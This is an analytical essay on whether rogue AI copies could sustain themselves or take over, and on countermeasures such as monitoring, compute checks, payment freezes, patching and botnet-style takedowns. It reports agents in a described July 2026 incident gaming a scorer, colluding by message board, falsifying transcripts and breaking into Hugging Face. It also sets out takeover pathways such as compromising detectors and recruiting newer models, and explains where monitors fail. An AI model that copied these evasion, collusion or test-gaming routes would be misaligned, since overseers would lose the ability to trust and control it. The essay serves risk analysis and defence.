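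Selection can work only if copies differ and pass on their differences. Copies with identical weights differ little, but they can pass on information outside their weights. Banyan Hill reports that in another part of Anthropic's study, each instance of a small model inherited notes on what its predecessors had tried.

Even then, small advantages take a long time to spread. Suppose one copy in a thousand belongs to a variant that grows 10% faster than the rest, which double every month. The variant would need about eight years to become half of the population, or ten months if it grew twice as fast as the rest. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, similarly said that evolution is very slow compared to deliberate design. Segerie agreed, but replied that the open-source community would do much of the designing, because people would want cheap and capable agents for themselves.

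Ngo's main objection was that a rogue AI would have to operate on the fringes of society. It would have to keep evading the people who want to shut it down, and also fool the police if it spent a lot of money. At the same time, it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers with far less computing power. He agreed that a rogue superintelligence would be terrible, but he thought AIs around human level were more dangerous inside important institutions. He compared rogue AIs to North Korea's weapons programme during a race between the United States and China to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a smaller problem, and it would fall further behind as the race went on.

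Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agreed with Ngo but worried that if people decided to slow AI down, rogue AIs might not slow down with everyone else. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. They could also have a huge amount of skilled labour, which no criminal group has ever had. Ngo replied that more labour would make them easier to detect, and that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue AIs as well. Greenblatt thought this was probably true, at around 60%, but not likely enough to reassure him.

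### When a growing AI falls behind

Ngo and Greenblatt are describing a race. If a developer has *D* chips and a rogue AI has *A*, and their stocks double every *d*_D and *d*_A months, the rogue AI catches up after

log₂(*D*/*A*) / (1/*d*_A − 1/*d*_D) months

If the rogue AI takes longer to double than the developer does, it never catches up, however long it keeps growing.

The table starts with one copy running on 8 GPUs and a developer with 1.7 million GPUs, about as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The developer therefore starts with about 210,000 times as many. The developer's stock of GPUs triples every year, except in the last column, where it stops growing.

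| Rogue AI doubles every | Its growth in a year | Developer's advantage after two years | Time to catch up | Time to catch up if the developer stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 4,096-fold | None; the rogue AI is ahead | 20 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 7,500 to 1 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 120,000 to 1 | 43 years | 9 years |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 480,000 to 1 | Never | 18 years |

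In the last row, the rogue AI doubles its hardware every year, yet after two years it is more than twice as far behind the developer. By then it could do more damage, but the developer's ability to build defences would have grown faster.

The last column tests Greenblatt's worry. During a two-year pause, a single copy could overtake the developer only if it doubled every six weeks or faster. A rogue AI that already had 10,000 GPUs when the pause began would need to double only about every three months. A slowdown is much riskier if there is already a large rogue population. The comparison somewhat understates the developer's advantage, because the developer could stop training new models and still use its 1.7 million chips to search for rogue AIs.

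One participant in the exchange suggested that a rogue AI good enough at hacking could have more computing power than any developer, perhaps by taking over 90% of the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a similar warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026. That July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that a more capable version of the swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

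But most computers on the internet, like the television boxes, are poor at running AI. Five companies own most of the chips that are good at it, and they would probably notice if those chips stopped serving paying customers. A botnet could cause enormous harm and still give its controller far less computing power than a frontier developer has.

A rogue AI could also advance by switching to a stolen model. In the *AI 2027* variant, criminals obtain a frontier model called Agent-2, and most of the rogue population switches to it within about a month. The developer loses its lead in model quality until it trains a better model on its much larger stock of hardware.

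Or they could wait for the next open-weight model. In Palisade's replication experiment, published in May 2026, the best open-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4, released in March, but far worse than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By this measure, open-weight models were at least three months behind Opus 4.6, though the comparison is rough because only the open-weight models were copying themselves.

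How much a three-month lag matters depends on how quickly the leading models improve. If their output per chip doubles every six months, a follower three months behind has about 70% of the leader's output per chip. If it doubles every month, the follower has an eighth.

### How much a short lead is worth

Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2019, about leading projects rather than rogue AIs. He claimed that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years or even four months might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and a company that used everyone else's discoveries while hiding its own might keep its lead.

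One reader doubted the German example because an army from 1939 would soon have run out of fuel and munitions in a world that couldn't supply them. Kokotajlo thought the army would have conquered western Europe before then.

He later found a different mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world discovers 100 ideas a year, a company with 300 ideas that nobody else has is three years ahead. If discovery speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

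On Kokotajlo's assumptions, the lead a company needs to dominate shrinks from 30 years to three, as fast as the lead it has, so it has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the acceleration. To increase that fraction, it has to produce a large share of the new ideas itself. If 90% of its progress comes from public research, its rivals get most of that progress too. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage.

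A rogue AI would do almost none of the world's research, so it is unlikely to gain a decisive lead like this. Public research would help it keep up, but it would fall behind fastest if the leading developers used their best models for secret research. One reader suggested secrets might become easier to keep, because spying and leaks wouldn't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure this would be enough to preserve a lead.

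Another reader pointed out that the 30 years came from the histories of the largest countries, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. A theory of how the largest power wins explains only the last few of those doublings. An escaped copy would start much smaller and need even more.

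### Would an AI risk changing its own goals?

A rogue AI with few chips could still catch up by making itself much more intelligent. But changing its own weights might produce a successor with different goals. KvmanThinking argued that an AI would have to be extremely intelligent to avoid this, and that an AI that intelligent could take over the world without improving itself first. If so, the capability gap is smaller than people assume when they think an AI must first become superintelligent.

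However, an AI needs different things to preserve its goals than to take over. An AI that is brilliant at research on its own mind but has only eight GPUs and no allies could work out how to preserve its goals while still being a long way from taking over.

A rogue AI that waited to change its weights until it could preserve its goals could improve only through better tools and notes. Meanwhile, as Josh Snider said in reply to KvmanThinking, companies will have their AIs work on better AIs whether or not those AIs can be sure what their successors will want. The rogue AI would therefore fall behind, which might give it a reason to act early or sabotage its competitors.

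The commenter faul_sname doubted that every AI would wait. If 99 out of 100 agents refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals, the remaining one will build it. This argument is good for a mixed population of AIs started by thousands of different people, but weaker for a million copies of a single model, which would probably all have the same reservations. If one agent did build a successor, the crossing would be faster, but the AI that ended up dominating might have quite different goals from the one that escaped.

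Others in the discussion asked why an AI should have stable goals to protect at all. Today's agents do the tasks people give them. faul_sname noted that an agent asked to speed up GPU code is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train an AI that competes with it. An agent whose only aim is in its written instructions could also give those instructions to a better model. The better model might follow them slightly differently, but the agent would have little reason to delay.

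Smaller changes carry some risk too. The rogue AIs in the *AI 2027* variant have too little computing power to train new models, so they fine-tune their existing weights and build better software around them. Some accidentally acquire harmful tendencies after trying to remove their own ethical limits. The scenario is a reasonable guess about what careless self-modification could do, but it isn't evidence that this would happen.

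### Sable, the fast case

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a much faster crossing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable secretly runs copies of itself outside its developer's control, makes money and recruits people. It holds back from building a more intelligent successor because it doesn't know how to make one that shares its goals. Then it causes a pandemic, and the survivors rely on AI so heavily that they give it far more computing power and control. Eventually it works out how to improve itself safely, and then nobody can stop it. Snider cites Sable as an example of an AI that becomes dangerous before solving its own alignment problem.

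The escape is plausible, but it would have to go unnoticed for much longer than anything similar has. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI spotted unusual activity three days later, according to IBTimes UK. Sable is better at hiding than those agents were. But it also needs every other developer's AI to miss its activities or leave them unreported, which is less likely if several companies have models of similar ability.

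The pandemic saves the most time, because people then give Sable the hardware it would otherwise have to acquire one doubling at a time, but it is also the most doubtful part of the plan. Frightened governments might shut down data centres rather than build more, especially if they suspected that an AI was responsible. A pandemic would also kill or disable some of the people who run power stations and chip factories, whom Sable still needs.

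Nobody knows how long the last step would take. Human researchers haven't worked out how to make a more intelligent AI reliably share their goals, and Sable might also need years to work it out. Its competitors would keep improving in that time, unless the pandemic had stopped them.

If each of the five steps, from the escape to the safe self-improvement, had an independent 70% chance of working, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. The steps aren't really independent, because an AI good enough to hide from its rivals would probably be good at the rest, and it could change its plan if something went wrong. But Sable would still need people to hand over the hardware. Otherwise it would have to keep doubling like any other rogue AI.

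## Check whether an AI could dominate without ever supporting itself

An AI could become able to dominate the world without ever being able to support itself. If it works for a developer, a company or a government, its owner pays for its chips and running costs, and may run it on thousands of times more hardware than an escaped copy could afford.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If each agent counts as one instance, and a copy runs 100 instances as in the earlier example, that is 300 copies. A single self-funded copy would have to double more than eight times to reach that number, and 300 copies would cost about $42 million a year at $16 an hour each. If the agents needed as much hardware as Kimi K3, at 49 requests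 for every 32 H100s, they would need nearly 20,000 H100s and cost about $470 million a year. Anthropic's real costs probably match neither figure, but Anthropic pays them, so its agents don't have to earn the money.

### Ngo's argument about AIs in sensitive jobs

Ngo considered escaped AIs the smaller danger. He argued that while those AIs were struggling to survive, people would be giving work to millions of other models. Some of those models might be misaligned, meaning they have aims their developers didn't intend, and some of the work would be very sensitive, such as building better AI.

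One participant answered that people would have to be incredibly stupid to do this, and that the world needed to stop both kinds of AI. That may be good advice, but developers are already giving AI this work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, and its role in the research doesn't show that it is misaligned.

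Ngo's argument also limits what tests of the lower threshold can show. Wijk had suggested that an AI probably couldn't pose a threat if it clearly lacked the hacking skills to avoid being shut down. Another participant agreed about rogue AIs, but pointed out that an AI could cause serious problems with the access its developer gave it, and that developers might give it a lot of access with few controls. Wijk accepted that his claim had been too broad. A model that can't rent a server or pass an identity check could still do harm if its developer has connected it to thousands of servers.

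However, the owner of an AI has legal authority over it and can refuse to give it more power. One reader of the debate thought that an AI working for a company would first have to pay, persuade or blackmail the management into supporting it. The reader also worried that there might never be an obvious moment to intervene, because buying more computing and letting the AI set up new servers are ordinary business decisions.

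### Watching an AI where it works

A developer can also record what its agents do and stop them immediately, which nobody can do to an AI hiding on unknown machines. Mint reports that Anthropic uses a monitor to check every action by the agents on its platform before it happens. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system checks what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

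People couldn't do all of this themselves. If checking one decision took ten seconds, a billion decisions would keep about 17,000 people busy full-time for a month. The company therefore depends on its automated monitors, and it can't tell how good they are from the number of actions they block. The agents may rarely try anything dangerous, or the monitors may miss most of the dangerous things the agents try.

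Somebody also has to be willing to switch the agents off. Suppose stopping them for a day costs a company $50 million and an alarm has a 1% chance of being real. Stopping them is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $5 billion of damage when the alarm is real. An AI takeover would be far worse than that, but a manager who has seen 99 false alarms may not believe the next one signals a takeover. The cost of stopping the agents also rises as they do more of the company's work.

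### METR's study of rogue deployments

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR investigated how far these controls could fail. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used them. They studied the models' capabilities and alignment, and how the companies monitored them.

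METR concluded that the agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. Such a deployment wouldn't be self-sustaining, because the company would unknowingly be paying for it, but it could still be large. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and a tenth of a percent of those (1,700) could run about 210 of the example copies, or 21,000 instances. An escaped AI would pay about $41 million a year to rent that many chips at October's price.

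Starting a minimal deployment of a few unauthorised agents is much easier than keeping them running through a determined search. Cotra's personal view in August 2026 was that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden and persistent deployment.

She also described how this might lead to a takeover. The agents would first compromise the systems meant to detect them, then recruit newer, more capable models. The company would keep supplying them with computing power and handing over more of its work, until the agents controlled its operations and the development of future AI. By then governments and militaries might depend on the same models, which would let the agents seize power by force.

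The agents in this story never need customers or their own chips, so most of the 20 doublings in the earlier estimate no longer apply. Instead, they have to stay hidden for long enough and win over each new model the company trains. If one model exposes the others, the company can wipe them all. Cotra forecasts the first step within six months, and the later steps depend on how much authority people give AI after that.

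### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cotra wrote this after helping to investigate an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

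The agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the work. But they thought the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes the agents' concern about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

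METR couldn't identify why the attack faded. Early on 12 July, many agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the central coordinators METR had found. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. But agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, and on 20 July it connected the agents to the break-in.

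The agents had all this computing power without earning anything. If all 1,200 had run at once on hardware like the Kimi K3 server, they would have filled about 25 such servers and cost roughly $260,000 over five days. A self-supporting AI would have needed that money before it could start. To investigate the agents, METR's team used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, mostly because there was far too much material for people to read.

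The incident also provides some evidence on whether AIs would cooperate against people. METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in, including some that had recognised it was unethical or outside their task. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But nearly all the agents were running the same internal research model. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. So the incident is much better evidence that instances of one model would work together than that AIs from rival companies would.

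These agents were still a long way from dominating anything. They broke into Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's own network and other outside systems, including a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. But they got only limited private data from Hugging Face, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, which they still hadn't found by 13 July. They often got in each other's way. They also depended entirely on OpenAI to keep their runs going, and the attack collapsed once many of those runs ended.

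Agents that wanted to stay in power would behave differently and would have to be better at hiding from people. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it saw were easily noticed tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. METR couldn't rule out more careful falsification, because it would have been harder to find.

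The incident leaves open whether a developer can watch its own AIs. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The company stopped them about seven weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. In early July, after heavy activity by the agents caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and unintentionally erased the agents' message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July.

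On the other hand, the July failure happened partly because OpenAI wasn't using controls it already had. It had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but hadn't been using them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. These results may be too optimistic, because OpenAI ran the checks itself and knew what to look for.

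### How an AI takes over from inside in AI 2027

The main scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows an AI that wins without leaving its developer. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. By September 2027 it is running about 300,000 instances of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, which is less than three doublings short of the 100 million human-level instances assumed earlier to match the opposition.

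Agent-4 doesn't share OpenBrain's aims. The company has put it to work on a successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, and a leak makes their concerns public. But a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, the company's best researcher.

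In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee carries on after some superficial fixes. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, and they rely on it more and more. Because of the race with China, they let it run military projects and build robot factories. It then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which the two governments take for a peace agreement. By 2030 robots can do the physical work that people used to do, and the AI kills almost everyone.

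In this scenario, somebody else pays for the AI's computing at every stage. The AI becomes dominant while it still needs human workers and becomes self-sufficient afterwards, which is the order Cotra considered possible. Testing whether the AI could earn enough to pay for its own computing would not have warned anybody.

The committee's decision is the weakest step in the scenario because it requires people to keep trusting a model after finding evidence against it. OpenAI did the opposite in July 2026, when it locked away the weights of the model that had driven the attack and delayed some of its training of other models. But OpenAI had never intended to release that model. Locking away a model that did most of a company's research, with a competitor close behind, would be a much harder decision.

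The scenario also requires AI research to be almost fully automated by late 2027. Anthropic's measure suggests rapid progress towards this, since Claude led less than 1% of the company's research as recently as February 2026. But leading a task under supervision is different from running a research programme, and the last part of a job can be the hardest to automate, as Lee argued about robots.

### When people hold the advantage

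In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. This gives a few executives and officials a decisive strategic advantage, even though the AI doesn't take over.

An obedient AI removes one of the usual limits on such a group. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse to help or expose the plot. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people to keep a secret, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody reveals it is about 37%. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 99%.

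Better alignment could make this problem worse if it only means that an AI does whatever its owner says. But an AI could refuse illegal orders if its developer had trained it to and the group couldn't retrain it. The group would also face rival countries with their own AI and weapons, and the developer's staff might notice what the AI was doing. A whole country could take the slower route in Sytsma's simulations, which doesn't require a plot.

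It may be hard to tell whether the people or the AI is in charge. In the ending where Agent-5 wins, the officials think for years that they are using it to defend their country. They give the orders, but they base them on what Agent-5 has told them. An obedient AI might look much the same from outside.

### Who pays, who can cut it off and what it already controls

To judge how far an AI inside an institution could get, it helps to ask who pays for its computing, who could cut it off in practice, and what it already controls. The first answer shows whether the AI can skip the lower threshold, supporting itself. The other two show how much stands between it and the upper threshold, being able to dominate the world.

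| Case | Who pays | Who can cut it off | What it already controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One self-funded copy | The AI itself | Its hosting company or the police, if they find it | A few rented servers |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, once it noticed them | Parts of OpenAI's research systems and, briefly, some outside systems such as Hugging Face's |
| Anthropic's research agents in August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of the company's research work, under supervision |
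| Agent-5 in *AI 2027* | Its developer and the government | Officially the same people, who rely on its advice | AI research, robot factories and military projects |
| An obedient AI serving a small group | The group, or the institution it runs | Mainly the group | Whatever the group has put under its command |

The second answer is the easiest to get wrong, because an owner may have the authority to stop an AI but be unable to manage without it. An owner can find out by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what stops working. An owner who gets all their information about the AI from the AI itself should find another source first.

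## Judge the mechanisms that depend on finding and stopping an AI

We can test every mechanism for stopping an AI by asking what people must still be able to see, own or switch off for it to work, and at what point between a self-sustaining AI and one that could dominate the world they lose that ability. For example, a bank can freeze an AI's account only if somebody can tell which account it is, and a company can shut down a model only if the model runs on the company's own servers.

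A mechanism that might stop a single self-sustaining copy could fail once the AI has grown into a large, scattered population, such as the 2,100 copies that email fraud might pay for. It might also fail against an AI near domination, which has around a million copies or controls institutions that people can't do without.

### Securing weights

Securing a model's weights can prevent an escape, but only while the developer holds every copy. It is therefore most useful before a self-sustaining copy exists. Better security can't recover weights that have leaked, and it doesn't help with an open-weight model, which anyone may already have downloaded.

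A developer should still protect its next model, because a rogue population that can't steal better weights will fall behind. If the leading models' output per chip doubles every six months, a population that uses the same stolen model for two years will end up producing a sixteenth as much per chip as the leaders. It could switch to a newer open-weight model, but everyone else could use that model too.

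An AI that is close to being able to dominate the world may not need to steal anything. If its developer uses it internally, it already runs on the developer's chips and may even help manage the developer's security.

### Withdrawing access to a hosted model

Some agents could copy themselves without having any model weights. Such an agent is a set of instructions, notes and login details that sends all its requests to a model on a company's servers. Copying it means copying a few small files, whereas Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. But the company can stop every copy at once by refusing their requests.

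An AI that carries its own weights is harder to copy, but no company can cut off its access to the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at AI companies would be "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, which ran on an open-weight model.

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant warned that AI companies couldn't shut down an agent that could move between them or fall back on an open-weight model. Another replied that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the first such agents would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. The second participant estimated a less than 20% chance that self-copying agents would cause serious harm that year, excluding scams started by people. But they agreed that a diverse population of these agents would be much harder to stop.

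The argument that open-weight models aren't good enough has weakened since then. In Palisade's replication experiment that May, the best open-weight model did as well as a GPT model released two months earlier. An agent can copy itself in much less time than it takes to run a business for a year, so this result doesn't rule out agents needing hosted models for the hardest work, but the companies that host those models are probably losing their lead over open-weight ones.

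Companies also have to recognise the rogue agents among their customers. Suppose 10,000 rogue agents and 10 million ordinary ones use a service, and a detector catches 99% of the rogue agents but wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 9,900 rogue agents and about 10,000 ordinary ones. A company might accept that many false positives during an emergency, but it would be reluctant to accept them every week.

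When an AI is close to dominating the world, the company may be able to cut off access but unwilling to do so. The committee in *AI 2027* faced this choice with Agent-4, which was doing the company's research.

### Customer checks by computing providers

A company that rents out chips can check who its customers are and what they want the chips for. This works only if people own the chips and are willing to turn customers away. In AISI's 2025 tests, every model failed the evaluation based on financial identity checks, so similar checks would probably have stopped a copy acting alone at that time. But those results are more than a year old, and a person working for the AI could pass the checks.

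Checks can help even if they never catch an AI, because they make it more expensive to start a copy. The example copy needs 125 hours to save the $500 to start another. If checks raise that cost to $2,000, it needs 500 hours. A population whose copies last 250 hours on average would grow if a new copy cost $500 but shrink if it cost $2,000.

The checks also become harder to avoid as the AI grows. Many small companies could supply the eight GPUs that one copy needs, but a million copies would need 8 million. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI chips, so an AI renting that many would almost certainly have to deal with at least one of them.

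Customer identity checks fail completely against an AI that hijacks its hardware. They are also of little use against one that controls a real company or ministry, because the provider would correctly identify the customer but wouldn't learn who was making the customer's decisions.

### Freezing payments

To freeze an AI's money, investigators must be able to recognise its payments, and a bank or exchange must be able to stop them. No one has to know where any of the AI's copies are.

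Blocking part of an AI's income can work well if its profit margin is small. If the example copy loses a tenth of its income, its hourly surplus falls from $4 to $2, and it takes twice as long to pay for a new copy. If it loses a fifth, it has no surplus. An escaped frontier model that earns two and a half times its running costs is much harder to stop, because investigators would have to block 60% of its income to remove the surplus.

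Savings delay the effect, since a copy with $10,000 that investigators can't reach could pay its rent for another 26 days. A scattered population might keep its money in many accounts, so freezing one stops only some of the copies. If it pools its money to grow faster, a single freeze does more damage.

An AI on hijacked machines pays no rent, so freezing its money wouldn't switch it off, but would make it harder for the AI to hire people or buy equipment. If an AI were near domination, a government that considers it essential might openly pay its bills, and no bank could freeze that money without the government's agreement.

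### Patching and isolating machines

An AI that steals computing power needs machines it can break into. Their owners can cut off its access by fixing security flaws or limiting which other machines each one can connect to. To do this, the owners must know which machines they have and still control them.

Guan and colleagues suggest using their worm's methods for defence. On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the 33 machines on the test network. A network owner who ran a similar program before an attack would have a nearly complete list of what to repair.

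The repairs would have to be quick. The worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused enormous damage through a flaw whose patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues therefore want owners to automate the testing of patches, and to weigh the time testing takes against how fast a worm could reach them. Their worm took about five days to reach half the network, which leaves time to respond, but faster chips and better models will shorten that time.

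They also recommend dividing networks into small sections and checking that every request for access is authorised. This limits the damage when a patch comes too late. Suppose each copy captures an average of three new machines before the owner of its machine removes it. If dividing the network puts 70% of the targets out of reach, that average falls to 0.9, and the worm dies out even if owners don't find every copy or patch every machine.

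Owners could start with the machines that have GPUs, because the worm can do very little on the others without a model to consult.

Detection is harder to judge from this experiment, because the worm left obvious traces that one built to hide might not.

Patching protects a machine against a single copy of an AI, and it slows the spread of many scattered copies wherever owners install the patches. It does nothing against an AI that has permission to run on its owner's chips. An AI near domination may also decide which machines get patched.

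### What past takedowns have achieved

In a coordinated takedown, police and companies in several countries seize servers, close accounts and arrest people at about the same time. They must identify enough of the network in advance and have legal power over it. A single hosting company could shut down one known copy of the AI. The best evidence on takedowns of a scattered population of copies comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

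Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows machines. In early 2009, an industry group took over the internet addresses the worm used to receive instructions, which mostly cut it off from its creators. Two small mistakes that March let the creators update some of the machines, which they later used to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people.

The Conficker worm persisted after its creators abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the botnet. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

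Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer use it. But machines that nobody cleans up can attract other attackers. Up to 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also had Conficker.

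Mozi shows that fast removal isn't enough if new infections are just as fast. This botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices has no central server. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to remove it. About two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted about 12,500 infected devices a day in *MoZombie*, down from an average of around 17,000 in 2022.

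Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the mean was 49 hours. To keep its numbers steady, Mozi must have caused roughly 4,000 to 6,000 new infections a day. Nobody seemed to be maintaining it, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022, but enough old, unpatched devices remained to replace the ones it lost. In September 2025, infections on one Pakistani network rose from 4 to about 1,000, probably because people had connected more old devices.

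But 83 long-lived devices, 0.02% of Mozi's network, appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the other devices. Mohammed and colleagues think removing such hubs could seriously disrupt the network. A rogue AI population might have similar hubs, such as the few machines with enough GPUs to run its model.

People who have lost their servers can also start again. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines police action against "booters", websites that knock a target offline for a fee. Police seized 48 of them in December 2022, and 23 never returned. Weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in one set of measurements and from about 80,000 to 40,000 in another, independent set. Part of the fall may have been the usual drop around Christmas. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, although the seized sites that came back had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Their customers had probably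 found other booters or other ways to attack.

Police tried again about four months later. All the booters they seized this time came back, and the number of attacks barely changed. The first operation may have already driven out the least committed operators.

*Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews earlier takedowns and warns that an incomplete one can make the next one harder, because the operators rebuild a more resilient system. It also cites research in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, although those that included seizures seemed to do best in the long run.

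These cases are imperfect evidence about AI, because Conficker and Mozi couldn't invent new methods by themselves and most of their victims barely noticed them. A rogue AI could adapt, but a large model is much easier to notice than malware on a router, and the owners of GPUs worth thousands of dollars would have a strong reason to recover them.

Even a successful takedown may not gain much time. If a population doubles every month, removing half of it sets it back by one month. Police who repeated the operation every six weeks would have to remove more than about 60% each time to shrink the population.

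Governments would also need to agree on what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to work out who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If other governments believed a hostile country was behind the attack, they might not help with the takedown. An AI close to dominating the world might be advising those governments, or running the systems that police would use to coordinate.

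### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It considers nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, and finds no reliable solution.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines. Each explosion would have strong effects over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take 150. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear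 powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

An internet shutdown could stop an AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. One approach is to withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, which would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Another is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks this might be easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are American and the other three are in allied countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day. But he doubts this would stop a capable AI, which needs website names much less than people do.

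Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through. Disconnecting it completely would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

These shutdowns would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine and organise this without the internet, while hospitals, banks, power companies and armies tried to work without it too. If a global shutdown cut the world's output by even a tenth, it would cost about $27 billion a day. One day would cost as much as 90 years of the email fraud that might support 2,100 copies, so a government would be very unlikely to order a shutdown to stop copies that were only committing fraud.

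Vermeer's third option is to release other AIs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would. People might also lose control of them, and restrictions that kept them safe could make them too weak to stop the rogue AI.

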